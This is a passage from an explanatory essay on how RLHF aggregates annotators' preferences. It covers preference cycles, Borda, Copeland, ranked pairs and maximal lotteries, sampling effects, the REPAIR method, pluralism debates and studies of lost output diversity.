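|---|---|---|
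| A over B | 60% | 45% |
| B over C | 80% | 65% |
| C over A | 54% | 39% |

The model understates all three majorities by about 15 percentage points. Each response wins one of the three contests and loses another, so lowering every majority by the same amount leaves its average win rate unchanged. Fitting the rewards keeps those averages and discards the circular part of the data.

Training thus ranks B above A, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A. If training favours higher rewards as strongly as in the earlier examples ($\beta = 3$), it multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 1.8. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one majority, but this one contradicts two because it also puts A above C.

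Another voting rule, called ranked pairs, contradicts only the smallest majority here. It takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts B over C (80 votes) and A over B (60), then drops C over A (54), which gives the ranking A, B, C. The annotators' answers don't settle whether B's better average should count for more than A's win over B, so the outcome depends on which rule is used.

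Borda can overrule a majority even where there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But Borda ranks red first, because red wins seven individual comparisons and blue wins six. Red leads because all five people prefer it to green, so removing green would put blue first.

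Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose 15 of the 40 annotators who rank the responses in the order A, B, C pretend to prefer C to B. B's average falls to 52.5 percent, and A, their favourite, comes first with 53 percent. Borda shares this weakness with every rule that always picks one winner from three or more options, except rules that let a single voter decide the result. Lying this way would take some planning, and contractors who rate chatbot answers rarely know how their colleagues vote. An organised group of users who send feedback on a public chatbot would have a better chance.

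### When each pair has only one annotator

Another result seems to contradict the Borda theorem. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that reward fitting always ranks a Condorcet winner first if exactly one annotator judges each pair. If the majorities form a complete ranking, the rewards reproduce it. Many public datasets have only one judgment per comparison, so Xiao and colleagues think the result helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

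The two results are compatible. If one person judges each pair, every preference share is either 0 or 100 percent, and a response's Borda score is the fraction of other responses it beats, so a response that beats all the others has the highest possible score. Borda and majority rule can conflict only when some wins can be larger than others, as in the colour example, where red's five-to-nothing win over green made up for its loss to blue.

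But the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single person's answer. If a developer asks one randomly chosen member of the 100 about each pair, A comes first 28 percent of the time, B 32 percent and C 11 percent. The remaining roughly 30 percent of the time, the three answers form a cycle, and all three responses get the same reward. The rewards agree with the recorded answers whenever those form a ranking, but the answers depend on who was asked.

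A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of prompts each produce three responses like A, B and C, and a different annotator judges each pair. If the model can't tell these prompts apart in any way that matters, it fits the overall shares of 60, 80 and 54 percent, and B comes first again. So collecting one judgment per pair guarantees agreement with a majority only if the model treats each prompt separately, which would make it useless on new prompts.

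Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", since developers use one annotator per comparison mainly to save money. When several annotators judge each pair, they propose taking a majority vote on the pair and fitting the rewards to the winners. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce their data to majority votes.

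Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it can't settle the cycle in the 100 annotators' preferences. A, B and C each win one contest, so they get equal rewards, even though B beats C with 80 votes and C beats A with only 54. With equal rewards, training leaves the relative probabilities of the three responses unchanged, so the language model's earlier tendencies settle the cycle without any input from the annotators.

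### How sampling picks the winner

Red beat blue only because green was in the pool. How often each response appears in the pool can also affect the ranking, because the Borda score averages over whatever developers sample. Suppose they draw both responses in each comparison from the same pool and count a comparison between two copies of a response as a tie. The 100 annotators' opinions are the same in every row of this table.

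| Share of pool (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 52.0% | 56.7% | 41.3% | B |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 54.1% | 48.5% | 38.3% | A |
| 80%, 5%, 15% | 49.9% | 46.5% | 51.7% | C |

B ranks first because of its large win over C. When C becomes rare, that win counts for less, and A's win over B decides the outcome. If A and B are equally common, A comes first whenever C makes up less than about 23 percent of the pool. When nearly all the responses are A, C comes first because it beats A. Whoever sets up the sampling therefore has much the same power as the chair who chose the order of the committee's votes, but is less likely to realize it.

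Paraphrases can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies is little evidence of what people want. Adding two paraphrases of B to an evenly sampled pool of A, B and C puts A first, with 55.2 percent to B's 54.0 percent. Annotators like every version of B equally, but A comes first because more of the comparisons are now against B, which A beats.

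Procaccia and colleagues devised one remedy, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, so adding another paraphrase hardly changes the rewards. Someone still has to define which responses are close. A measure based on wording may rate two answers that differ by a single "not" as almost the same, although no annotator would treat them as the same answer. Ranked pairs avoids the problem in this example because it uses the size of each majority, not how often developers sampled the pair. But it needs enough annotators on every pair to measure those majorities, and it ranks only the responses on the list.

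There is a reasonable argument for letting sampling affect the ranking. In standard training, the language model produces the responses in the pool, so a response's Borda score measures how often people would prefer it to what the model would otherwise have said. On that view, C should score well when the model nearly always answers A, because 54 percent of people prefer C to A.

This argument depends on a close match between the pool and the model's own outputs. The match is weaker when a team uses a ready-made reward model or an old dataset whose responses came from other systems. It also weakens during training. If the model switches from A to C, 80 percent of the annotators would prefer B to its new answer, but the old comparisons still reward C. New comparisons against C would favour B, and comparisons against B would favour A, so frequent updates could keep the model cycling through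 the three answers instead of settling on one.

### Repairing the data before training

Some developers would rather remove cycles from the data than leave them to the reward fit. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues also propose a method called REPAIR for training judge models. It has four steps:

1. For each item, take the number of comparisons it won, subtract the number it lost, and divide by the number it took part in. An item that won three of its four comparisons has a win-loss rate of 0.5.
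2. Rank the items by this rate.
3. Turn the ranking back into comparisons, including pairs that nobody had judged. Leave out pairs whose order the ranking doesn't settle.
4. Train the judge on the new comparisons. An optional extra set asks the opposite question, such as which of two summaries is less coherent.

The new comparisons can't contain a cycle because they all come from one ranking. Liu and colleagues tested the method on people's choices between summaries. They reversed 10 percent of the training labels at random to simulate noise, then trained three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This table compares the copies with the original model on 200 test cases. Transitivity is the share of five-item sets that contain no cycle.

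| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 81.1% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% |
| Comparisons after REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% |
| After REPAIR, with opposite questions | 69.7% | 95.2% |

REPAIR made the judge more transitive with almost no loss of agreement with people. However, most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary training on the noisy data. REPAIR also roughly doubled the number of comparisons, from 14,800 to 30,900, so some of the remaining gain may come from the extra data rather than from removing contradictions.

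The test provides little evidence about legitimate cycles. Before Liu and colleagues added noise, 98.4 percent of the sets of five had no cycles. Afterwards, 87.6 percent had none, so nearly all the cycles that REPAIR removed were errors the researchers had introduced. A method that deletes every cycle will score well on such data even if it cannot recognise a cycle worth keeping.

REPAIR would replace the 100 annotators' cycle with a ranking, as reward fitting does, but more thoroughly. The win-loss rate is twice the share of comparisons won, minus one, so with equal sampling it gives the Borda ranking. The rates are 0.20 for B, 0.06 for A and −0.26 for C. REPAIR would therefore write "B over A" into the training data as a clean label, although 60 annotators had chosen A over B. With ordinary reward fitting, a developer can compare the model's predictions with the annotators' choices and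 find a 15-point gap, but after REPAIR the mismatch would be hidden unless someone had kept the original data.

This hardly matters for some uses, such as sorting long lists. Liu and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini ranked summaries slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo, although GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with people a little more often on single pairs. They attribute Phi-3-mini's better ranking to its greater transitivity. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.339, compared with 0.335 for GPT-3.5-turbo. When both judges saw each pair in both orders, the correlations were 0.380 and 0.363.

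A judge can also be made consistent in more than one way. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check a chatbot's behaviour against a list of 57 rules based on OpenAI's published specification for its models. A judge would often find a violation when asked about one rule at a time but none when shown the whole list. With all 57 rules, the two methods disagreed in 40 to 80 percent of scenarios, depending on the judge.

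Liao and colleagues trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdicts on the whole list match its verdicts on single rules. They say that training it the other way round would have been equally valid, and that developers should make the choice openly. These contradictions aren't preference cycles, but removing either kind of inconsistency means changing some of the judge's verdicts, and the demand for consistency doesn't determine which.

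### Better reward models expose more cycles

The choice of rule would still matter with a more capable reward model, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows. A typical reward model turns each response into a list of features, called an embedding, and computes the reward from those features, so two responses with the same features must get the same reward.

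Let $\bar p$ be the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and $\tilde p$ the average of that share over all pairs with the same two sets of features. Let $\hat p$ be the share the reward model predicts. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess error, beyond what remains for someone who knows every $\bar p$, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{excess error} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\big].$$

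$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second part, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the preferences that remain visible into a single set of rewards.

In their example, annotators' preferences over three responses form a cycle in which each response beats the next by two to one. A crude embedding gives the first and third responses the same features. The first beats the second and the third loses to it by the same margin, so the merged pair ties with the second. The cycle no longer appears, and all the error is embedding loss. A richer embedding gives all three responses different features. The embedding loss falls to zero, but no rewards can reproduce the cycle, so all the error is now agreement cost.

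The same pattern appeared in people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations. As the number of embedding dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total error was often lowest at a medium number of dimensions.

In the example, both embeddings give the same total error, because the best either model can do is predict a tie for every pair. More generally, if a richer embedding keeps every distinction the cruder one made, its best possible reward function is at least as accurate, since that function can ignore the extra detail. Cruder reward models are therefore not inherently better at handling cycles. When the total error does rise with size, the cause must be something else, such as limits on the rewards or an imperfect fit.

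The agreement cost is above zero whenever the log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, which can happen even when the majorities form a consistent ranking. For example, the annotators who chose A+ over A 90 percent of the time, but were split evenly between each of these and B, would produce an agreement cost without a majority cycle.

The split still helps diagnose why a reward model predicts people's choices badly. A better model should help if most of the error is embedding loss. But if most of it is agreement cost, a better model of the same kind will settle the same conflicts by the same rule, so the developer has to look at the conflicts themselves, starting with whether they come from different people, different criteria or uneven attention.

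### Training toward an assembly's votes

Developers can also change whose preferences they train a model to match. *Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes "utility control", which retrains a language model so that its preferences match those of a chosen group. The researchers chose a simulated citizens' assembly, modeled on real ones in which ordinary members of the public discuss an issue and reach a decision. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that its answers matched the distribution of the assembly's preferences. On comparisons held back for testing, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its political bias also fell visibly.

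This method specifies whose views count, which ordinary preference training seldom does, but an assembly's majorities can still cycle. If the 100 annotators were the assembly, a model that always sided with the majority would score 100 percent on the test and have cyclic preferences, so it would have no utility function to control. A model with a strict ranking could score at most 67 percent, and one with the Borda ranking would score 33 percent. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a model has coherent values, and a perfect score might show that it lacks them.

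A simulated assembly also wouldn't have the authority to settle such a cycle. Coyne reserves that authority for real, representative groups. Simulated citizens may provide evidence of what real citizens would say, if someone checks their answers against those of real citizens, but the simulated ones haven't agreed to anything.

### Is Borda a bad rule?

Defenders of current practice can say that some rule is unavoidable and that, given Arrow's theorem, ranked pairs must have faults too. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are critical of RLHF but concede in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that it is unclear what should replace it.

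They can also say that Borda tends to choose compromises. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours responses that do reasonably well against many others over responses with a narrow majority behind them. B fits this description.

| Response | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 26 | 34 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 34 | 46 |

B has as many first places as A and far fewer last places. Someone who wanted an answer that few people would dislike could reasonably choose B, even knowing that 60 of the 100 prefer A. The usual objection, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that the same tendency rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. How serious that is depends on the question, since blandness does little harm in an answer about a medical form but a lot in a poem.

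A more ambitious defence is that RLHF serves its users well on average. Researchers measure this by distortion, the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit that a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. According to Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) found that distortion can grow exponentially as annotators choose more consistently between responses they value differently. That finding prompted their reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful as the best possible one when the sampled responses match what the model produced before this training. When they don't match, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The analysis assumes that training caps very large rewards.

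This is a point in favour of current methods, and it confirms that sampling is their main weakness. It doesn't show that Borda is the best rule. Halpern and colleagues studied training without a penalty for drifting from the original model, which puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score. They report that, in the worst case, this method's distortion is at least about twice that of the best rule using the same comparisons, and may be much higher.

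Average benefit is also a different standard from majority support, and comparisons can't fully measure it because they record which response people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly, while students who need the money lose a great deal. Borda and majority voting both choose the wrong response in this case. If the 40 annotators who prefer B to A care much more than the other 60, B may be the better answer, but a developer couldn't learn that from the comparisons.

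Some rule is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't justify hiding which one is used. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training objectives as implicit aggregation rules whose underlying values often go unexamined. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can make at least some of those values explicit. If each person's benefit depends additively on a known set of features, a developer can maximise average benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose. In the college example, such a limit could protect the students who need to hear about the grants. Developers would have to estimate preferences for each person or group, which the usual pooled data don't allow.

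Applying several rules to the same comparisons before training takes much less work. In the colour example, blue wins under ranked pairs and Copeland, while red wins under Borda. With the 100 annotators, A wins under ranked pairs, B wins under Borda, and Copeland produces a tie. On many prompts all three rules will give the same result, and the developer can fit rewards without worrying about which rule the rewards follow. Where the results differ, someone has to choose between the rules and can record the reason.

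## Whether removing cycles suppresses plural values

Replacing a cycle with a ranking could do three kinds of harm when people hold different values. One group's view could disappear from the model's answers, a number could obscure a contested decision, or the model could confidently rank options that have no ranking. Only the last depends on a cycle or a gap in people's preferences.

### Three possible harms

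Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put this case to members of the American public in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Response A helps her think about what her faith requires, B sets out her medical and legal options, and C encourages her to talk to someone she trusts. If the 100 annotators rank these responses as they did before, the fitted rewards are 0.08 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.36 for C. The table shows how often the model gives each response after training, if it gave each one a third of the time before training.

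| Strength of training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 3$ | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 13% | 87% | 0.2% |

According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers typically use settings equivalent to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. Even at a $\beta$ of 10, C has nearly disappeared, although 20 annotators ranked it first.

The cycle didn't cause this. With only two responses and annotators split 60 to 40, the same training ($\beta = 10$) makes the model give the majority's favourite 98 percent of the time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the model always gives the majority's favourite, however small the majority. A cycle can weaken this effect, since a perfectly even one produces equal rewards and leaves the original mix of answers unchanged.

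Removing the cycle from the data first, as REPAIR does, would make C disappear faster, because rewards fitted to the cleaned labels would be much further apart.

Training can also hide how a conflict between values was decided, which is a separate problem. In another question from the same study, a parent says their ten-year-old son won't do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. One response might recommend firm limits, and another finding out what the boy enjoys doing there. Choosing between them means deciding how much a parent's authority should count against a child's interests. After training, all that remains of that decision is a pair of rewards, say 0.27 and 0.08. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether the annotators disagreed, what they disagreed about or which rule settled it. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly complain that developers can audit the data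 without learning what values lie behind each choice. This harm doesn't require a cycle, and it remains even if the model gives the better answer.

A false ranking misleads the user. Suppose someone asks whether to look after their elderly father at home, hire a carer or move him to a nursing home. When people compare these options in pairs, a majority prefers home to a carer, a carer to a nursing home, and a nursing home to home. A model trained on their choices might reply that a carer is best and home is second best. A user who takes this as a summary of what most people think will be wrong, because the majority preferences don't form a ranking. *Diverse Preference Learning* says that models trained on preferences tend to be very confident whether or not they are right. A reward model could still give the highest score to an answer that explains the disagreement, but only if annotators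 prefer such answers.

### Do cycles protect minorities?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that cycles are good for democracy. Pluralists hold that a democracy is more stable when its divisions cut across one another, so that people who oppose each other on one issue are allies on the next. Miller observed that these are essentially the preference patterns that make majority decisions unstable. He saw this instability as an advantage, much as Buchanan had, because it gives the losers a reason to keep taking part.

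Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gives a short proof of the central claim, that a cycle in the majority's preferences rules out permanent losers, people the majority goes against on every pair of options. If someone were a permanent loser, the majority's preferences would be the exact reverse of that person's ranking. Since the person's ranking is transitive, its reverse is too, so the majority's preferences would contain no cycle. In the example of the 100 annotators, where there is a cycle, each annotator agrees with at least one of the three majorities. If 60 of them had ranked the responses A, B, C and the other 40 had ranked them C, B, A, there would be no cycle and the 40 would lose every comparison.

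Cycles aren't the only protection, however. Miller describes three voters choosing among four options, with different favourites but the same second choice. That second choice beats every other option. Each voter loses when the shared second choice faces their favourite but wins when it faces either of the other two options, so there are no permanent losers and no cycle.

Miller also concedes that winning a comparison may not matter much if neither option is the final choice. This is a serious weakness when we apply the argument to a chatbot. The 20 annotators who rank the responses C, A, B are on the winning side in two of the three comparisons, but if the chatbot always answers B, they get their last choice every time.

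In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker, another political scientist, drew the opposite conclusion from cycles. Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) explains that Riker argued votes don't reveal what the people want, because agenda-setters can exploit cycles, voters can misreport their preferences and different voting rules can produce different winners. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Riker calls even honest outcomes meaningless because nobody can distinguish them from manipulated ones. In his view, elections are useful only because they let voters remove officials.

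Gerry Mackie thinks Miller and Riker both start from a false picture of politics. He argues that cycles are absent or trivial among large electorates. Consistent with this, Todd and Volić found that fewer than 1 percent of the elections they studied lacked a Condorcet winner. Riker had replied to such evidence that politicians contrive cycles on the issues that matter most, for example by introducing new options. In *New dimensions* (2003), a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie reports that he examined each of Riker's historical examples and found every one mistaken.

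Mackie also presents Miller with a dilemma. If majority cycles can lead anywhere, any minority can win, but extreme policies that most people oppose can win too, and the resentment would outweigh the benefit to losers. If cycles stay among moderate options, they do little for a minority whose views are far from the centre. Coalitions can also change without a cycle. If five voters are placed like the dots on the five face of a die, the voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the other four. All six of these coalitions would choose the same central policy.

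Riker's argument can have worrying uses. In *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, Mackie recalls someone knowledgeable about China saying that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Annotators' preferences can still be informative when they cycle, so a developer would be wrong to ignore them on similar grounds. Even if responses A, B and C form a cycle, annotators may prefer all three to a fourth by a wide margin, which is a clear reason not to use the fourth.

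The comparison with democracy fails where Miller's argument most depends on it. Voters can accept a defeat because they will get to vote again, but there are no regular elections for models, and the losing annotators can't demand that the developer retrain one. An update that moved the model from B to A would benefit the annotators who rank B last, but only because of the developer's timing.

Mackie's reassurance doesn't apply well to preference training either, because preference data are more like small online polls than national elections. Riker's worry about agenda control is therefore more pressing here, especially since the choice of which responses to sample can change the Borda ranking.

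But a chatbot also has an advantage over a legislature. A country has one abortion law at a time, while a chatbot can give different answers to two users on the same day. If users can get another point of view by asking for it, the people whose preferences lost in training lose less than the losing side in a legislature does.

### What experiments show about lost diversity

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still get the other view from a model after one-sided training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. For each of six pairs of opposite values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested both copies on questions they had held back.

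The table shows average results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of comparisons.

| Share of questions on which the model... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the trained side when given no instructions | 50% | 100% |
| follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% |

The loss was much smaller when the model could answer in its own words. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the average score for answers written under instructions to take the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leaned toward that side. A little extra training on matching answers to values also recovered the opposing view, bringing the last two figures in the table above 90 percent and leaving the model's default mostly unchanged.

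Dierking and colleagues also tried RLHF, using preference data in which every comparison favoured the same side. The model chose the trained side by default on 52 percent of questions with the weakest training ($\beta = 5$) and 92 percent with the strongest ($\beta = 1000$). These figures are rough, because in both cases the trained models put only 41 percent of their probability on the two answer labels. They also provide no evidence about cycles, which are impossible with only two answers.

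Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied more realistic training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. For 13 of these models, they generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The next table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

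| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Only the middle stage, preference optimization, uses comparisons between responses. Think had lost most of its diversity before that stage, after training on reasoning written by just two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost more during preference optimization. Models that skipped the first two stages kept 93 percent of their diversity.

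Think's loss was larger, 78 percent, on prompts from PRISM, which the researchers used to test for plural values. Its answers there still tended to contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was just incoherent. Less diversity isn't always worse. Both versions lost 63 percent of their diversity in creative writing, but a judge model preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97 percent of the time.

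Other work suggests further causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, which concentrates a model on a few outcomes even when several are valid. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour conventional responses, so even a reward that fitted their judgements perfectly would favour such responses. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's outputs, and that it can also correct some models that start out more varied than the data.

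None of these studies isolates the removal of cycles from the other causes. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that fitting rewards suppresses views by removing cycles. Suppose that in a second group, 45 percent prefer A to B, 65 percent prefer B to C and 39 percent prefer C to A. This group's majorities rank the responses B, A, C, so they have no cycle. Yet each response wins the same average share of its comparisons as it does among the 100 annotators. With equal sampling, the fitted rewards are therefore the same, and so are the trained models. C disappears just as fast in both cases, so the annotators' cycle can't be the cause. Training loses the information that 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

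Researchers could test this by training models on each group's comparisons, once with fitted rewards and once with a method that can represent cycles. Since the groups have the same average win rates, any consistent difference in diversity between them would have to come from the pattern of preferences, not from one response being more popular overall.

### The case against a single utility function

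Even if removing cycles doesn't narrow a model's answers, a single score may still be a poor way to represent values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of their choices leaves out the reasons for them. People may also have no common measure for some of their values, in which case no utility function describes even one person correctly. The paper also argues that rationality doesn't require such a function, and that an AI system can have coherent preferences within a particular task without ranking every possible outcome.

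The problem gets worse when developers combine many people's answers. An annotator may have judged only which response is less harmful, but training can treat that verdict as an overall preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit learned rewards to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another. For other tasks, they want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standard of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. Different systems could then follow different standards.

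This is a stronger argument for allowing gaps in a ranking than for allowing cycles. Negotiation may not avoid cycles, since majorities could also have cyclic preferences over the proposed standards. Negotiation would do more to address hidden decisions, because people who negotiate a standard have to say what they are agreeing to.

### A moral graph and its cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to build a standard of this kind from the values of 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot asked each participant what they pay attention to when they make difficult choices. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values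 and 100 arrows.

They used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the best value for a given situation. PageRank counts indirect support, so if people think A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. This makes good use of limited data, but it relies on something close to transitivity. In a cycle, the support a value passes on eventually comes back to it.

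Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a question is really about which group gets its way. They admit that their process "has no answer what to do with these cycles" and suggest separate, personalised models or another method, such as voting. Separate models would at least keep each group's view available. Voting on pairs of values could reproduce the cycle, so they would still need a rule to resolve it.

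They found only one small cycle in their own graph and ignored its arrows. They also left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4 percent of the time, and let the model decide those cases. But finding one cycle is weak evidence that values rarely conflict in this way, because 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs and 100 arrows can cover less than 3 percent of them. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged people to agree.

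### Pluralism without cycles

The study still supports the reply that removing cycles need not suppress plural values, because different values often don't produce a cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues report that many apparent conflicts disappeared once participants said where each value applied. For instance, one value might suit a user in distress and another a user who wants information. The conflicts that remain may also be splits without a cycle. If a developer measured pluralism by counting cycles, two opposed groups of 60 and 40 would score zero, even though the 40 lose every time.

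A related reply is that people with transitive preferences can still disagree. Each of the 100 annotators has a transitive ranking, so requiring one from every individual would exclude nobody's values. The two largest groups of choices in the Moral Machine data also each followed a ranking, but they differed on whether to protect children or high-status adults. Serving people like these takes more than one ranking, but none needs to contain a cycle.

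The most practical reply is that an incoherent adviser may serve nobody. If the chatbot follows the majority on every pair of options for the elderly father, a daughter who asks about two options at a time could pay for one move after another and end up with the option she started with. The advice also wouldn't match any one person's ranking. It might not reflect a divided public either, since Li warns that preference training may produce models with incoherent values and unpredictable behaviour.

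This is a good reason not to act on the cycle, but the chatbot can still tell the daughter about it. It could explain that whichever arrangement she picked, most people would prefer another, and ask whether cost, safety or company matters most to her father. Her answer may be enough to rank the three options for him, even though the public has no ranking.

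## Training methods that do not need a single ranking

When annotators' preferences form a cycle, a developer can train the model to give different responses, with probabilities that depend on the size of each majority. Other methods avoid merging the rankings by training several models, or one for each user. All of these methods still determine what the model will say, and some of the choices involved are as contestable as the Borda ranking.

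### Maximal lotteries

In a two-player game, each player picks a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's pick. The first player scores the majority margin between the responses, which is the percentage of annotators who prefer the first player's pick minus the percentage who prefer the second's. The second player scores the negative of that margin. With the 100 annotators, A scores 20 points against B, B scores 60 against C, and C scores 8 against A.

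Anyone who always picks the same response will lose to an opponent who has noticed. A safer strategy is to pick at random, with probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. These probabilities are the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. If $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities, the average winnings against each response are

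$$\text{against A: } 8p_C - 20p_B, \qquad \text{against B: } 20p_A - 60p_C, \qquad \text{against C: } 60p_B - 8p_A.$$

None of these may be negative, which here means all three must be zero. The probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio 60:8:20, so the model should answer A 68 percent of the time, B 9 percent and C 23 percent. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share because B's only use in the lottery is to beat C, and C's advantage over A is small.

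If the aim is to please people, the lottery does worse than always answering B. Under the lottery, a randomly chosen annotator gets their first choice 35 percent of the time and their last choice equally often. If the model always answered B, they would get their first choice 40 percent of the time and their last choice 20 percent of the time. The case for the lottery is that no response, and no other lottery, can win a majority against it on average, whereas 60 of the 100 annotators would vote to replace B with A.

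The lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, and exact copies of a response share that response's probability. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, it is the only rule that meets versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that, among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries achieve close to the lowest possible worst-case distortion, a measure of lost average benefit, when annotators choose very consistently. They also warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are, so paraphrases remain a problem.

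Maximal lotteries can change abruptly when preferences shift slightly. If three annotators switched from preferring C over A to preferring A over C, C would still get 24 percent. If five switched, A would be the Condorcet winner and C would get nothing. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three chatbots and two groups of users. English speakers prefer the first chatbot to the second and third, and the second to the third, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer the third to the first by 80 to 20, which completes a cycle. If English speakers make up 49 percent of users, the lottery gives the first and third chatbots almost half each, but if they make up 51 percent, it gives the first chatbot 100 percent.

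Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the lowest win rate in any group. In this example, it uses the first chatbot two thirds of the time and the second chatbot the rest of the time, and wins at least 40 percent of comparisons in either group against any opponent. Always using the first chatbot would guarantee only 20 percent. When Khalaf and colleagues divided real votes from Arena by language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over four models. But someone has to choose the groups, and dividing users by age instead of language could produce a different lottery.

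A more basic objection is that a lottery answers moral questions by chance. If the model used the 100 annotators' lottery for the Christian girl considering an abortion, it would help her think about her faith 68 percent of the time and set out her medical and legal options 9 percent of the time. Another girl in the same situation might get a different answer for reasons unrelated to either of them. The proportions are fair, if at all, only over many conversations, and she has only one of them. Randomness is easier to accept for a poem, where variety is welcome and little depends on which version the user gets.

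### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody could write out the game for every possible response to every prompt, so developers need a way to approach its solution through training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed one. In outline, this kind of training works as follows:

1. Developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It assigns no score to either response alone.
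2. The language model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The opponent is often the same model or an earlier version of it.
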